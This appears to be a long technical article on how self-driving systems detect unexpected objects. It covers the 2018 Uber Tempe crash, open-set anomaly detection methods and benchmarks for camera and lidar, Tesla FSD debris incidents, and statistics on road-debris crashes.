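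Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 s before the original impact and began braking 1.4 s before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

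### The operator and Uber's safety culture

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, around the time the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before impact. According to Green, Vasquez has said that she was only listening to the show and was looking at a work app on another phone.

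The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed away from a crosswalk.

NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes some of the gaps at Uber's self-driving group, which had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. She had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

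According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the impact. Green disputes this in *Death By Uber Part 2*. Local police had measured how far away a driver could see a pedestrian, then reduced the distance to allow for drivers who do not expect one. Green applies similar reductions to the NTSB's shorter sight distance and gets about one second, which is too little for some normal drivers to respond. But Green also calls the police method highly questionable, so the result is better evidence against the police's reasoning than for a one-second limit. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her.

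In *Death By Uber 4*, Green also objects that naming Vasquez as the probable cause contradicts the NTSB's own evidence that people are poor at supervising reliable automation. Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash. The NTSB does not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean blame. Vasquez later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, while Arizona did not hold Uber liable. However responsibility should be divided, a more attentive operator would not have corrected the software's predictions.

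### Uber's changes and the simulated crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 40 km/h. Each car now had two operators and a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber's revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

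Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after these changes. That is encouraging, but the cars were now driving at little more than half their earlier top speed, which gave the software more time to check a hazard before braking hard.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a software version from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the impact, at a distance of 88 m, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 s before the impact and prevented the crash. Since this version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough by itself to prevent the crash.

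NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group. In April 2024, the NTSB closed its recommendation that the group finish setting up a safety management system.

### Detected but misjudged

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, and the failure began when the software tried to recognise her. A car can avoid something moving into its path without knowing whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian, but Uber's software relied on the label to predict where she was going and to decide whether to use her earlier positions. This made the changing labels more dangerous than they needed to be.

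Detecting pedestrians at night can still be difficult. Radar and lidar detected Herzberg early, but she becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. A car with only cameras might have detected her much later, although a recording can be darker than the scene was.

A car can also label a hazard correctly and still fail to respond to it. *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) describes the group's earlier trials, in which a driver-assistance car approached an orange traffic cone. In many trials the car detected and labelled the cone but did nothing to avoid it, and in many others it did not recognise the cone.

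Methods that don't need to classify an object could have kept detecting Herzberg, but they would still have needed her earlier positions to predict that she would step in front of the car.

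## Detecting objects that belong to no trained category

Uber's software had categories for pedestrians and bicycles but did not classify Herzberg consistently. A sofa or a ladder in the lane can be harder to identify, because the software may have no category for it. Researchers have tried several ways to detect such objects. Most start with a network trained on a fixed list of categories and look for signs that none of them fits.

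### Why a fixed list fails

A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel of a camera image or every point of a lidar cloud. It learns the categories from hand-labelled datasets. Cityscapes, the usual dataset for street images, has 19 categories: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) keeps this list and adds two labels, "anomaly" and "void".

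SemanticKITTI, a widely used lidar dataset, also has 19 categories, including tree trunks and parking areas. Neither list has an entry for animals or fallen cargo. SemanticKITTI's labellers put benches, rubbish bins and advertising posts into a catch-all class, but Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that benchmarks usually leave that class out. Another large dataset, nuScenes, has one class for debris and another for things that people push or pull. These classes help mainly with objects that resemble the labelled examples.

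The network first computes a score for each category. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

where z_i is the score for category i and K is the number of categories. Suppose a network knows only cars, pedestrians and road, and gives a sofa the scores 4, 1 and 1. The share for "car" is then 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 91%. The sofa is none of the three, but the shares have to add up to 100%, so the network appears to be confident that it is a car.

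Softmax also discards useful information, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. Scores of 0, −3 and −3 give the same 91%, even though they indicate much less evidence for every category.

Real networks make errors of this kind. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair on the road that a lidar network labelled "road". Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair that another network labelled "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The "road" label is more dangerous because it gives the planner no reason to brake. A planner would probably brake for a stationary "vehicle" in its lane, although a wrong label can also cause the system to predict the object's movement wrongly, as happened in Tempe.

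Detectors that draw boxes around objects can also miss an object altogether. In training, they usually treat everything without a label as background, so they can learn to ignore an unlabelled ladder just as they ignore a patch of tarmac.

### Using the network's own uncertainty

The simplest anomaly score is 1 − max p, where max p is the largest of the shares. If a network splits its confidence 40/30/30, the score is 0.6 and the region looks suspicious, but the sofa above scores only 0.09. The method therefore detects an unknown object only if the network is unsure how to classify it. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) still uses this formula for a first rough map of suspicious regions, with a threshold of 0.1, just above the sofa's score.

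Other scores use the raw values before softmax. One of them, called energy, is

E = −ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

For scores of 4, 1 and 1 the energy is −4.09, and for 0, −3 and −3 it is −0.09. The higher energy suggests that the second object is more likely to belong to no trained category, whereas softmax gives both objects the same probabilities. But energy doesn't help with the first sofa, because it produced a high score for "car".

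Networks trained on lidar data are also biased towards common categories, because roads and buildings supply most of the points in a typical dataset and bicycles supply very few. Li and colleagues therefore train an extra module to learn the pattern of scores the network normally produces for each category. The module adjusts the weight of the anomaly score according to how well a new point fits those patterns.

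Another approach is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This fails when they all make the same mistake, and it can raise false alarms. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), one such ensemble marked many ordinary road and building points as probable anomalies.

### Training with artificial unknown objects

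Nobody can photograph every object that might fall off a lorry, so researchers make artificial examples. For cameras, they cut objects out of a general photo collection and paste them into street scenes. They then train the network to spread its confidence evenly over its categories wherever a pasted object appears, while still classifying the rest of the scene as before. Real unknown objects should then produce the same even spread. But pasted objects often differ from the scene around them in lighting, sharpness and texture, and the network may learn to react to those differences.

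Pasting objects into lidar scans is harder, because a real object also blocks beams from reaching whatever is behind it, and the density of its points depends on the sensor. Li and colleagues deform the road instead. Their program picks a random patch of road and generates a smooth random pattern over it. It raises the points where the pattern is strongest, then labels the largest connected bump as unknown. The bump is irregular and keeps the sensor's point spacing.

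Li and colleagues also considered using objects outside the dataset's category list. Most of these are rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so a network trained on them tends to memorise a few shapes. The researchers still use these objects, but with a softer target than for the artificial bumps.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, add artificial boxes, cylinders, ellipsoids and random solids to lidar training scans. They move each affected lidar point along its original ray to where the ray would have hit the new object. All these objects stand on the ground or rise out of it, so a network trained on them may be worse at detecting a chain that hangs across a driveway.

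### Looking for regions that no mask claims

Many newer networks propose about a hundred masks for the whole image, each with a category and a confidence score, instead of classifying every pixel separately. An object from a trained category normally gets a high-confidence mask, but an unknown object may not get one.

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, set out one version of the calculation, which they take from an earlier method called Maskomaly. Every pixel starts with an anomaly score of 1. For each mask with a confident category, the program computes

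new score = min(old score, 1 − m·c)

where m is the probability that the pixel belongs to the mask and c is the confidence in the mask's category. If a "car" mask covers a pixel with m = 0.95 and c = 0.98, the pixel's score falls to 0.07. A pixel that no confident mask covers keeps its score of 1.

Working with whole regions reduces scattered false alarms. The method still misses an object that a confident mask wrongly covers, as with the chair labelled "other-vehicle". Maskomaly also gives extra weight to four masks that tended to respond to unknown objects in one trained network. Anyone who retrains the network would probably have to find new ones.

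### Matching the image to text

CLIP is a model that was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to judge how well an image matches a text. Yan and Elger use it to check suspicious spots on the road. Their program fills in the outline of the area that the segmentation network labelled as road and looks for gaps inside. It cuts each gap out of the photo and compares it with 19 sentences, one for each Cityscapes category, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one sentence gets a confidence above 0.8, the program treats the object as known and lowers its anomaly score to 0.05. Otherwise it raises the score to 0.99.

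CLIP's similarities also go through softmax, which divides all the confidence among the listed options, so a list of 19 sentences has the same weakness as a list of 19 categories. Yan and Elger partly avoid this by including general sentences, such as "an unexpected object on the road", that an unfamiliar object can match. A larger problem is that CLIP checks only the gaps. If the segmentation network labels an armchair as road, it leaves no gap, and CLIP never receives the picture.

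The same technique makes open-vocabulary detection possible, in which an engineer can search images for "ladder" or "deer" without collecting labelled examples of them. The engineer still has to think of the right words, and a match doesn't show whether the object is in a dangerous place. Mu and colleagues argue that models of this type have no explicit way to represent whether an object belongs where it is.

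Large general models can help detect unfamiliar objects without using text. *SAFe* (2026) estimates how common each of such a model's internal features is within each known category and gives rare features a high anomaly score.

However, running several large models in sequence takes time. Mu and colleagues list one such system that takes 0.28 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 8 m. Their own single network takes 0.07 seconds, enough for the car to travel about 2 m. The two systems ran on different processors, so the comparison is rough.

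### Occupancy prediction

Occupancy prediction can detect an object without identifying it. A lidar pulse that returns from 40 m away has hit something there, and the space it crossed on the way is probably empty. With every scan, the software updates the odds that each small volume of space is occupied.

If the odds that a given volume contains something start at 1 to 99, and each return from it multiplies them by four, the probability that it is occupied is 4% after one return, 39% after three and 91% after five. At ten scans a second, the fifth return comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car moving at 30 m/s covers 12 m in that time. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, which repeated false echoes are not.

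Cameras don't measure distance, so a network has to learn to estimate which volumes of space are filled. It projects features from several images into a common three-dimensional grid and, during training, compares its estimate with a correct answer, for example from a lidar on the recording car. In September 2022, Tesla's engineers presented a network of this kind that combines images from the car's eight cameras and also estimates how the filled volumes are moving. The Chinese supplier Huawei uses lidar as well as cameras in its General Obstacle Detection network.

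A camera network also depends on its training examples, and can mark an occupied volume as empty if they included few similar objects. Low objects are a problem for any sensor. If each volume is 20 cm high, a plank 5 cm thick may share a volume with the road surface and be indistinguishable from it. Tesla still warns in its European manual that FSD may drive too fast for debris, years after the company presented its network.

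Researchers have begun to combine the two ideas by giving filled volumes an anomaly score. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) lists one camera system that does this. However, the best-known benchmarks score pixels or lidar points, so their results are weak evidence of how well the occupancy networks in cars work.

### How the benchmarks keep score

Most benchmarks report two numbers, one of which is average precision (AP). To calculate it, the tester ranks all pixels or points from most to least suspicious and goes down the list. At each one that really belongs to an unknown object, the tester notes what share of the list so far belongs to unknown objects. AP is the average of these shares. For example, if a scan has ten points and the two unknown ones rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and AP is 75%. Random guessing gives an AP roughly equal to the share of unknown points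 in the data.

The other number is the false-positive rate at a 95% detection rate, or FPR95. The tester lowers the threshold until the method finds 95% of the unknown points, then measures the share of normal points it also flags. AP depends mostly on the points the method ranks highest, while FPR95 depends on the unknown points that are hardest to find.

A low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms, because almost everything in a street scene is normal. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,960 lidar scans with about 194 million points, of which 87,499 belonged to unknown objects. Their FPR95 of 10.61% means the method wrongly flagged 20.55 million normal points to find 95% of the unknown ones, or about 83,000. That is roughly 10,500 false alarms per scan, and nearly 250 for every unknown point found.

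### The camera benchmarks

*Lost and Found* was the first public dataset to focus on small hazards and lost cargo. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) recorded its 112 sequences with a pair of cameras in 13 street settings and labelled 2,104 frames. They placed 37 types of obstacle on the road, including a pallet and a football, and treated anything flatter than 5 cm as harmless.

Their own method, developed at the carmaker Daimler, used no categories. For each small patch of the image, it tested whether a flat surface or an upright one better explained the difference between the two cameras' views. It found obstacles 5 cm high from 20 m away with few false alarms. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at about 49 km/h could stop within that distance. The method gives results only where the surface has enough texture to compare, so it could have difficulty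 with smooth, evenly coloured objects.

Later researchers corrected the labels, because the dataset counted children as anomalies but not adults. On the corrected set of 100 images, the softmax score reaches an average precision (AP) of 6% and Maskomaly 17%. Yan and Elger raise Maskomaly's AP to 67% by adding the road outline and CLIP, and to 75% by also adding the general sentences. The best result that Mu and colleagues list is 93.55%, from a camera method called PixOOD.

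Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) designed the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark to have more variety, and kept its labels secret so that nobody could tune a method to them. The anomaly track has 100 images from the web with 26 types of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 images, some showing snow or darkness, with 31 types of object on the road itself, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

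In 2021 the softmax score reached an AP of 28.0% on the anomaly track and 15.7% on the obstacle track. The best method, which trained on pasted-in objects, reached 85.5% and 85.1%. It did much worse when Chan and colleagues counted whole obstacles rather than pixels. On the obstacle track it missed 136 of 388 obstacles, even though an overlap of little more than a quarter counted as a detection, and it reported 151 that were not there. AP is measured over pixels, and a large object close to the camera covers so many of them that it can hide failures on several small objects.

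By 2026, pixel-level scores were close to the maximum. Mu and colleagues reach 96.59% on the anomaly track. On the obstacle track, MultiShiftSeg has the best AP in their comparison, 95.29%, with an FPR95 of 0.07%. *SAFe* also reports state-of-the-art results on that track. An FPR95 of 0.07% still corresponds to about 570 wrongly flagged pixels in an average image, while the smallest obstacles cover only about 50.

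### The lidar benchmarks

Nekrasov and colleagues extended the same test to lidar in 2025 with their STU benchmark. They drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past buckets, chairs, surfboards, a computer monitor and other objects. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences with unknown objects on quiet roads, with spotters at both ends to warn of approaching traffic. The other two show objects they came across in normal driving. A scan has around 100,000 points, and typically only a few dozen belong to an unknown object.

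The methods that worked with cameras did badly. The best of them, an ensemble of three networks, reached an AP of 5.17% and an FPR95 of 58% on the test sequences. A mask-based method that does well on the camera benchmarks reached an AP of 0.81%, and it found 95% of the unknown points only by also flagging every normal one. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to networks that label unfamiliar objects as known classes with high confidence.

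Less than a year later, Li and colleagues reached 61.31% on the same test sequences using their bumps in the road and correction for common categories. Most other papers report results on STU's 19 public validation sequences. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced REL, one of the first methods designed for this task, and LIDO followed in 2026.

| Method | How it finds unknown objects | AP on STU validation |
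|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Disagreement between three networks | 6.94% |
| REL | Energy score, trained with raised road points | 10.68% |
| LIDO | Comparison with typical features of known categories | 27.54% |
| ReinSeg | Retrained LIDO with added camera information | 35.67% |
| Reconstruction alone | Errors in reproducing normal scenes | 85.13% |
| COVAL | Filling in hidden regions and comparing paired views | 89.00% |

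In the reconstruction method of Jiang and colleagues, a network learns to reproduce the features of normal scenes, on the assumption that it will reproduce unknown objects badly. The size of the error alone does not reliably identify an unknown object, because ordinary bushes and kerbs also vary a lot, so the program also checks whether the pattern of errors is unusual, whether it persists over up to four earlier scans, and whether the point fits its surroundings. Jiang and colleagues combine this method with a network that uses categories, because each finds objects that the other misses, and they report the best results so far on these sequences.

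ReinSeg, by Zhang and colleagues, performs well below the leading methods, but its results show the effect of adding camera images to lidar. Most of the drop in false alarms came from retraining LIDO, which cut the number of normal points flagged at a 95% detection rate from 67.54 million to 24.94 million. Adding the camera images cut it further, to 20.55 million, and raised AP from 30.02% to 35.67%. The images could change each lidar feature by at most 10% of its size, and without that limit AP fell to 18.43%.

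*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) adds data from bad weather. It contains 12,661 lidar scans and images from six cameras, recorded across 52 scenes in clear and cloudy weather, rain, snow and darkness. The unknown objects include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, metal barriers, backpacks, shopping trolleys and fallen signs. The networks train only on scenes without these objects.

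The highest AP on DriveOSS is 12.57%, but the method that achieved it has an FPR95 of 100%. It ranks some unknown objects near the top of its list, which raises AP, but gives others such low scores that it can find them only by flagging everything. LIDO has the lowest FPR95, at 32.66%, but its AP is only 4.44%, compared with 27.54% on STU, even though the average DriveOSS test scan contains about 300 unknown points and the average STU validation scan about 45. Yan and colleagues did not test COVAL, the reconstruction method or the method of Li and colleagues, so it is not yet known whether the best lidar methods also fail on DriveOSS.

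Adding cameras gave mixed results. With camera images, one network became much better at labelling known objects in ordinary scenes, but its average precision for unknown objects fell with all five anomaly scores that Yan and colleagues tried.

### Odd texture and real danger

A method can score well on these benchmarks by reacting to unusual texture rather than recognizing hazards, and Mu and colleagues argue that most camera methods learn to do this. Traffic cones and rubbish bins, for example, are common at the roadside in street images. One in the middle of the lane is a hazard, but its surface looks the same, so a method that looks for unusual texture may miss it. Training with objects pasted in from other photo collections makes this worse, because those objects nearly always look out of place.

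They address this by training the network on images of familiar objects in the wrong place. A program takes objects such as bins from Cityscapes images and places them on the road, and people remove images that look physically impossible, such as those with floating objects. This produced more than 6,000 training images in which only the object's location is wrong. The network also has a component that relates each part of the image to its neighbours.

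On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs, average precision (AP) was 89.38% with ordinary pasted-in objects alone. It rose to 92.08% with a second set of artificial road anomalies and to 94.13% with the misplaced familiar objects. This supports the argument only indirectly, because RoadAnomaly shows mainly animals, rocks and debris. A test with cones and bins in the lane would be more convincing. The method still raises false alarms for a horse-drawn carriage or distant mountains when nothing similar appeared in training. It is also weaker on very small obstacles, with an AP of 77.81% on the cleaned-up Lost and Found images.

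Other 2026 papers also take location into account. Yan and Elger search for gaps in the road. Jiang and colleagues train a network to predict what kind of feature should appear at a point from its surroundings, and raise the anomaly score if the actual feature is unexpected. DriveOSS labels an object outside the 19 categories as unknown only if it is on or right beside the drivable surface, so a bin on the far side of the pavement doesn't count.

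How dangerous an object is depends on more than its location. DriveOSS includes foam blocks and bags of rubbish as well as metal barriers, and a method gets the same credit for each point it detects, whichever of these objects the point is on.

### From a benchmark to a moving car

A driving system has to set its threshold before it encounters an object, but FPR95 uses a threshold chosen using the true labels. Yan and colleagues therefore fixed each threshold on one set of scenes and applied it to another. They measured the overlap between predicted and real unknown points, as a share of all points in either group. The best result was 1.07%. False alarms also replaced correct labels. LIDO's average overlap for the 19 known categories fell from 41% to 23% when unknown-object detection was added.

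STU also excludes distant objects, counting only those within 50 m that return at least five lidar points. Under the same assumptions as before, a car travelling at about 83 km/h can stop within 50 m, but at 108 km/h it needs about 79 m. A perfect STU score would therefore not show that a car can detect a chair on a motorway early enough to stop.

Most of the scores also treat each image or scan separately, while a car approaching an obstacle gets many chances to detect it. If a method found an object in half of all scans, and its misses were independent, it would find the object at least once in five scans 97% of the time. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a network that labels an armchair as road from 40 m away may well do the same from 35 m. The benchmark scores don't show how often a miss repeats in the next scan, and neither STU nor DriveOSS measures the distance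 at which a car first detects an object and keeps detecting it.

The scores also don't give the number of false alarms per hour. Nearly all test sequences for unknown objects contain at least one such object, while a real car can drive for hours without meeting any. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on scenes with no unknown objects and found that reconstruction produced fewer false alarms than their category-based network.

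Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". These tests use research models and don't measure whether a car would brake. A carmaker's system may do better, because it can combine data from several sensors over time and learn from far more driving. To find out, testers have to put real objects in front of real cars and record when the cars slow down.

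## Debris on the road

In August 2026 a Tesla owner posted a dashcam recording of his car driving over a log across a wet, foggy country road. The car was travelling at 32 mph (51 km/h) with FSD on, and it did not brake or swerve. According to Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, the car was running version 14.1 Lite, which Tesla compressed to fit its older Hardware 3 computer. The owner accepted that he should have been paying attention, but thought the car should also have stopped.

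In *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees*, Williams describes how a second car with the same software did not slow down for a fallen tree at night. Its driver stopped in time, then tried the same spot three more times with the same result.

A better-known collision happened in September 2025. Justin Demaree, who runs the YouTube channel Bearded Tesla Guy, set off with a friend in a nearly new Model Y, hoping FSD would drive from San Diego to Jacksonville, Florida, without help. About 60 miles (97 km) into the trip, the car hit a piece of metal at roughly 75 mph (121 km/h) and left the ground. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* that FSD did not brake or swerve. The passenger had spotted the object well in advance, according to Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025),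 but the driver put his hands on the wheel only at the last second.

Dnistran and CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025) call the object a metal ramp, while Futurism's *Bumpy Road* calls it a girder. Of the repair estimate of more than $22,000, about $17,000 was for the battery, which Tesla replaced under warranty. A technician said the battery already had a fault, which the impact may have made worse. The collision broke part of the suspension.

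### What a recording can establish

The recordings show that the objects were visible and that the cars did not slow down, but they don't show why. The software may have failed to detect the log in the fog, misclassified it as a shadow or a patch of wet road, or measured it and classified it as low enough to drive over. The car would keep the same speed in each case. The dashboard display doesn't establish which of these happened, because it may not match what the planner uses. As in Tempe, investigators would need the car's internal records to find out.

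The software probably failed to recognise the fallen tree as an obstacle, because a large tangle of branches and leaves is hard to mistake for something a car can safely pass over. The result was the same all four times, which makes a random lapse unlikely. In California, the metal lay low on the road, and Demaree's passenger at first thought it looked like roadkill, so the software could just as well have detected the object and misjudged the danger.

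A track test could help separate these explanations. If a car drove over a log lying flat but stopped for the same log propped up on blocks, the problem would probably be the log's height or the software's estimate of that height. If the car stopped in neither case, the software probably did not recognise the log as an obstacle.

Recordings are also a poor guide to how often such failures happen, since people tend to post dramatic ones. Jalopnik cites a test by the car reviewers Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y did not steer around debris, so the tester had to. The test is useful support because Edmunds was not attempting a record, but it does not establish a failure rate.

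### Small objects at long distances

Debris has no typical shape. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) sorted the objects in 426 debris crashes in Michigan. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, accounted for 29% of the crashes and fallen cargo for 19%. The cargo included sofas, kayaks and a chicken coop. Methods for detecting unknown objects are designed to handle this variety, but they still need a usable sensor signal. Debris is usually low and stationary, and radar software often discounts echoes from stationary objects, so detection relies heavily on cameras and lidar.

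Suppose an object 10 cm high lies 80 m ahead, about the distance a car needs to stop from 108 km/h. Its height in the camera image is

h = f·H / Z = 2,000 × 0.10 m / 80 m = 2.5 pixels

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's height and Z its distance. For a lidar whose beams are 0.1° apart vertically, the gap between neighbouring beams at that distance is

s = Z·tan(0.1°) = 0.14 m

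The vertical gap between beams is larger than the object's height. If the beams fall at random heights, one hits the object in about 72% of scans. In the rest, one beam passes over the object and the next hits the road in front of it.

| Distance | Height of a 10 cm object in the image | Gap between lidar beams | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 pixels | 3.5 cm | 49 km/h |
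| 40 m | 5 pixels | 7 cm | 73 km/h |
| 80 m | 2.5 pixels | 14 cm | 109 km/h |
| 120 m | 1.7 pixels | 21 cm | 135 km/h |

The speeds assume the same reaction time (0.5 s) and braking (7 m/s²) as in earlier sections.

Even a beam that hits the object can be hard to interpret. A single row of points 10 cm above the expected road surface could come from a plank, or from a road that rises by 10 cm over 80 m. A second row higher up would make an upright surface much more likely. But two beams are certain to hit the object only when it is within about 29 m, and the car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 61 km/h or less.

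Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, propose using this geometry to set speed limits for driverless cars. They analyse a conventional lidar algorithm that separates obstacles from flat ground without a neural network. The smallest obstacle it is sure to detect has a height of

y = a·x + b

where x is the distance and a and b depend on the lidar. If a safety standard required cars to detect everything at least 10 cm high, engineers could calculate the distance at which a given lidar guarantees this, and then the highest speed from which the car can stop in time. Bansal and colleagues argue that nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a neural network. They suggest running the simpler algorithm alongside the network to catch obstacles it misses.

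Camera software often makes the problem worse by shrinking the image to save computing time. For *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) recorded motorway driving from a lorry with 8-megapixel cameras. The 10 cm object at 80 m would be nearly 5 pixels high in these images, but the camera networks they tested could handle them only at a third of that resolution, which would leave the object 1.6 pixels high. Another network divided the road into a grid with cells 1.25 m wide, so a tyre would fill only part of one cell. Ghilotti and colleagues found that such heavy downsampling erases small debris and lost cargo.

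Lorries need to detect debris even earlier. At 120 km/h, a range of 80 m gives about 2.4 seconds of warning, and Ghilotti and colleagues put the stopping distance of a fully loaded lorry at 150 to 200 m or more. Their best image detector scored 64% within 50 m, 43% between 150 and 250 m, and 15% beyond that. These scores average over vehicles, people and signs as well as debris, so they don't show how well the detector finds debris alone. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) resamples the image to help the network find small, distant objects, which raised the score beyond 250 m from 18.5% to 32.6%.

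Resolution alone probably doesn't explain the collision with the log. Williams notes that Hardware 3 cars have 1.2-megapixel cameras, while newer Teslas have 5-megapixel ones, so with the same field of view an object appears about half as tall in pixels on Hardware 3. But at 51 km/h, with gentler braking of 5 m/s² for the wet road, the car needed only about 28 m to stop. At that distance, a log 30 cm thick would be about 11 pixels high even with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and it would stretch across the lane. Low contrast in the fog and the compressed software are more likely causes.

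### Driving over, braking or swerving

A car that detects debris in its lane can drive over it, brake or swerve, and each of these can be the wrong choice.

A flattened carton is harmless to drive over, but a steel ramp can wreck the suspension or throw the car off course. The Virginia Tech study *Understanding Crashes Involving Roadway Objects with SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a passenger car can generally pass over an animal less than 15 cm high without losing control. If the same limit applied to debris, many common objects would be close to it. The tyres and tyre pieces in the study's recordings averaged 17.6 cm high and the ladders 13.3 cm. At 80 m, an object 15 cm high appears 1.25 pixels taller than one 10 cm high in the camera described above.

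A mattress and a concrete block of similar height do very different damage, so height alone doesn't determine how dangerous an object is. Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, but a car that avoided every object above a fixed height would also brake hard for empty boxes.

Braking is often the safest response to debris, but a vehicle close behind may hit the car. Hard braking also lowers the front of the car, which leaves less clearance if the car has to pass over it.

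At high speed, swerving takes less road than stopping. Moving 2 m sideways takes about 1.6 seconds if the car accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² for half that time and slows its sideways movement at the same rate for the other half. Including the half-second reaction time, a swerve at 108 km/h takes about 64 m of road, compared with 79 m for a full stop. At half that speed, the swerve takes 32 m and the stop only 24 m. A swerve is safe only if the space beside the car is free and the tyres keep their grip.

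Fred Lambert, who wrote Electrek's article on the coast-to-coast attempt, says he was following a lorry in a Tesla in 2020 when the lorry drove over a blown-out tyre, leaving him less than two seconds to react. With a ditch on his right and a car on his left, he braked and drove over the tyre. He was using Autopilot and doesn't know whether the car detected the tyre.

### How human drivers cope

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American Automobile Association, estimates that debris played a part in an average of about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023. Those crashes led to an average of 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year, with a range of 55 to 89 for the deaths. National databases don't record debris reliably, so the researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan to find what share of likely cases involved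 debris, then applied the results to the whole country. The estimates exclude live animals and debris in work zones.

| Type of crash | Crashes a year | Injuries a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling or flying object | 23,284 | 2,237 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle hits an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 1,852 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Driver avoids an object, then crashes | 5,764 | 1,378 | 35 | 6.1 |

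Crashes that happened after a driver avoided an object make up 11% of the total but 49% of the deaths. In most of them the driver had swerved. The foundation concludes that hitting debris may in some situations be less dangerous than a sudden evasive manoeuvre. This seems right, but the death rates don't measure how much more dangerous swerving is, because the data leave out drivers who swerved or drove over something without crashing, and people may swerve more often for large objects that would have done serious damage.

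*The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016), an earlier study by the same foundation, estimated 125 deaths a year. The recent figure is lower, but the methods differ too much for this to show an improvement. Tefft also found that 33% of debris crashes happened on Interstate highways, compared with 8% of other crashes. High speeds probably make loads and tyres more likely to come loose, and they give the drivers behind less time to respond.

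Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, so Li and colleagues used recordings from cars that volunteers drove between 2010 and 2013. They examined over a thousand crashes and near-crashes involving animals, debris, kerbs and other objects, and judged which response would have been safest. Drivers chose a safe response in 71.9% of the events with animals or debris, most of which involved animals. For debris alone, the figure was 64%.

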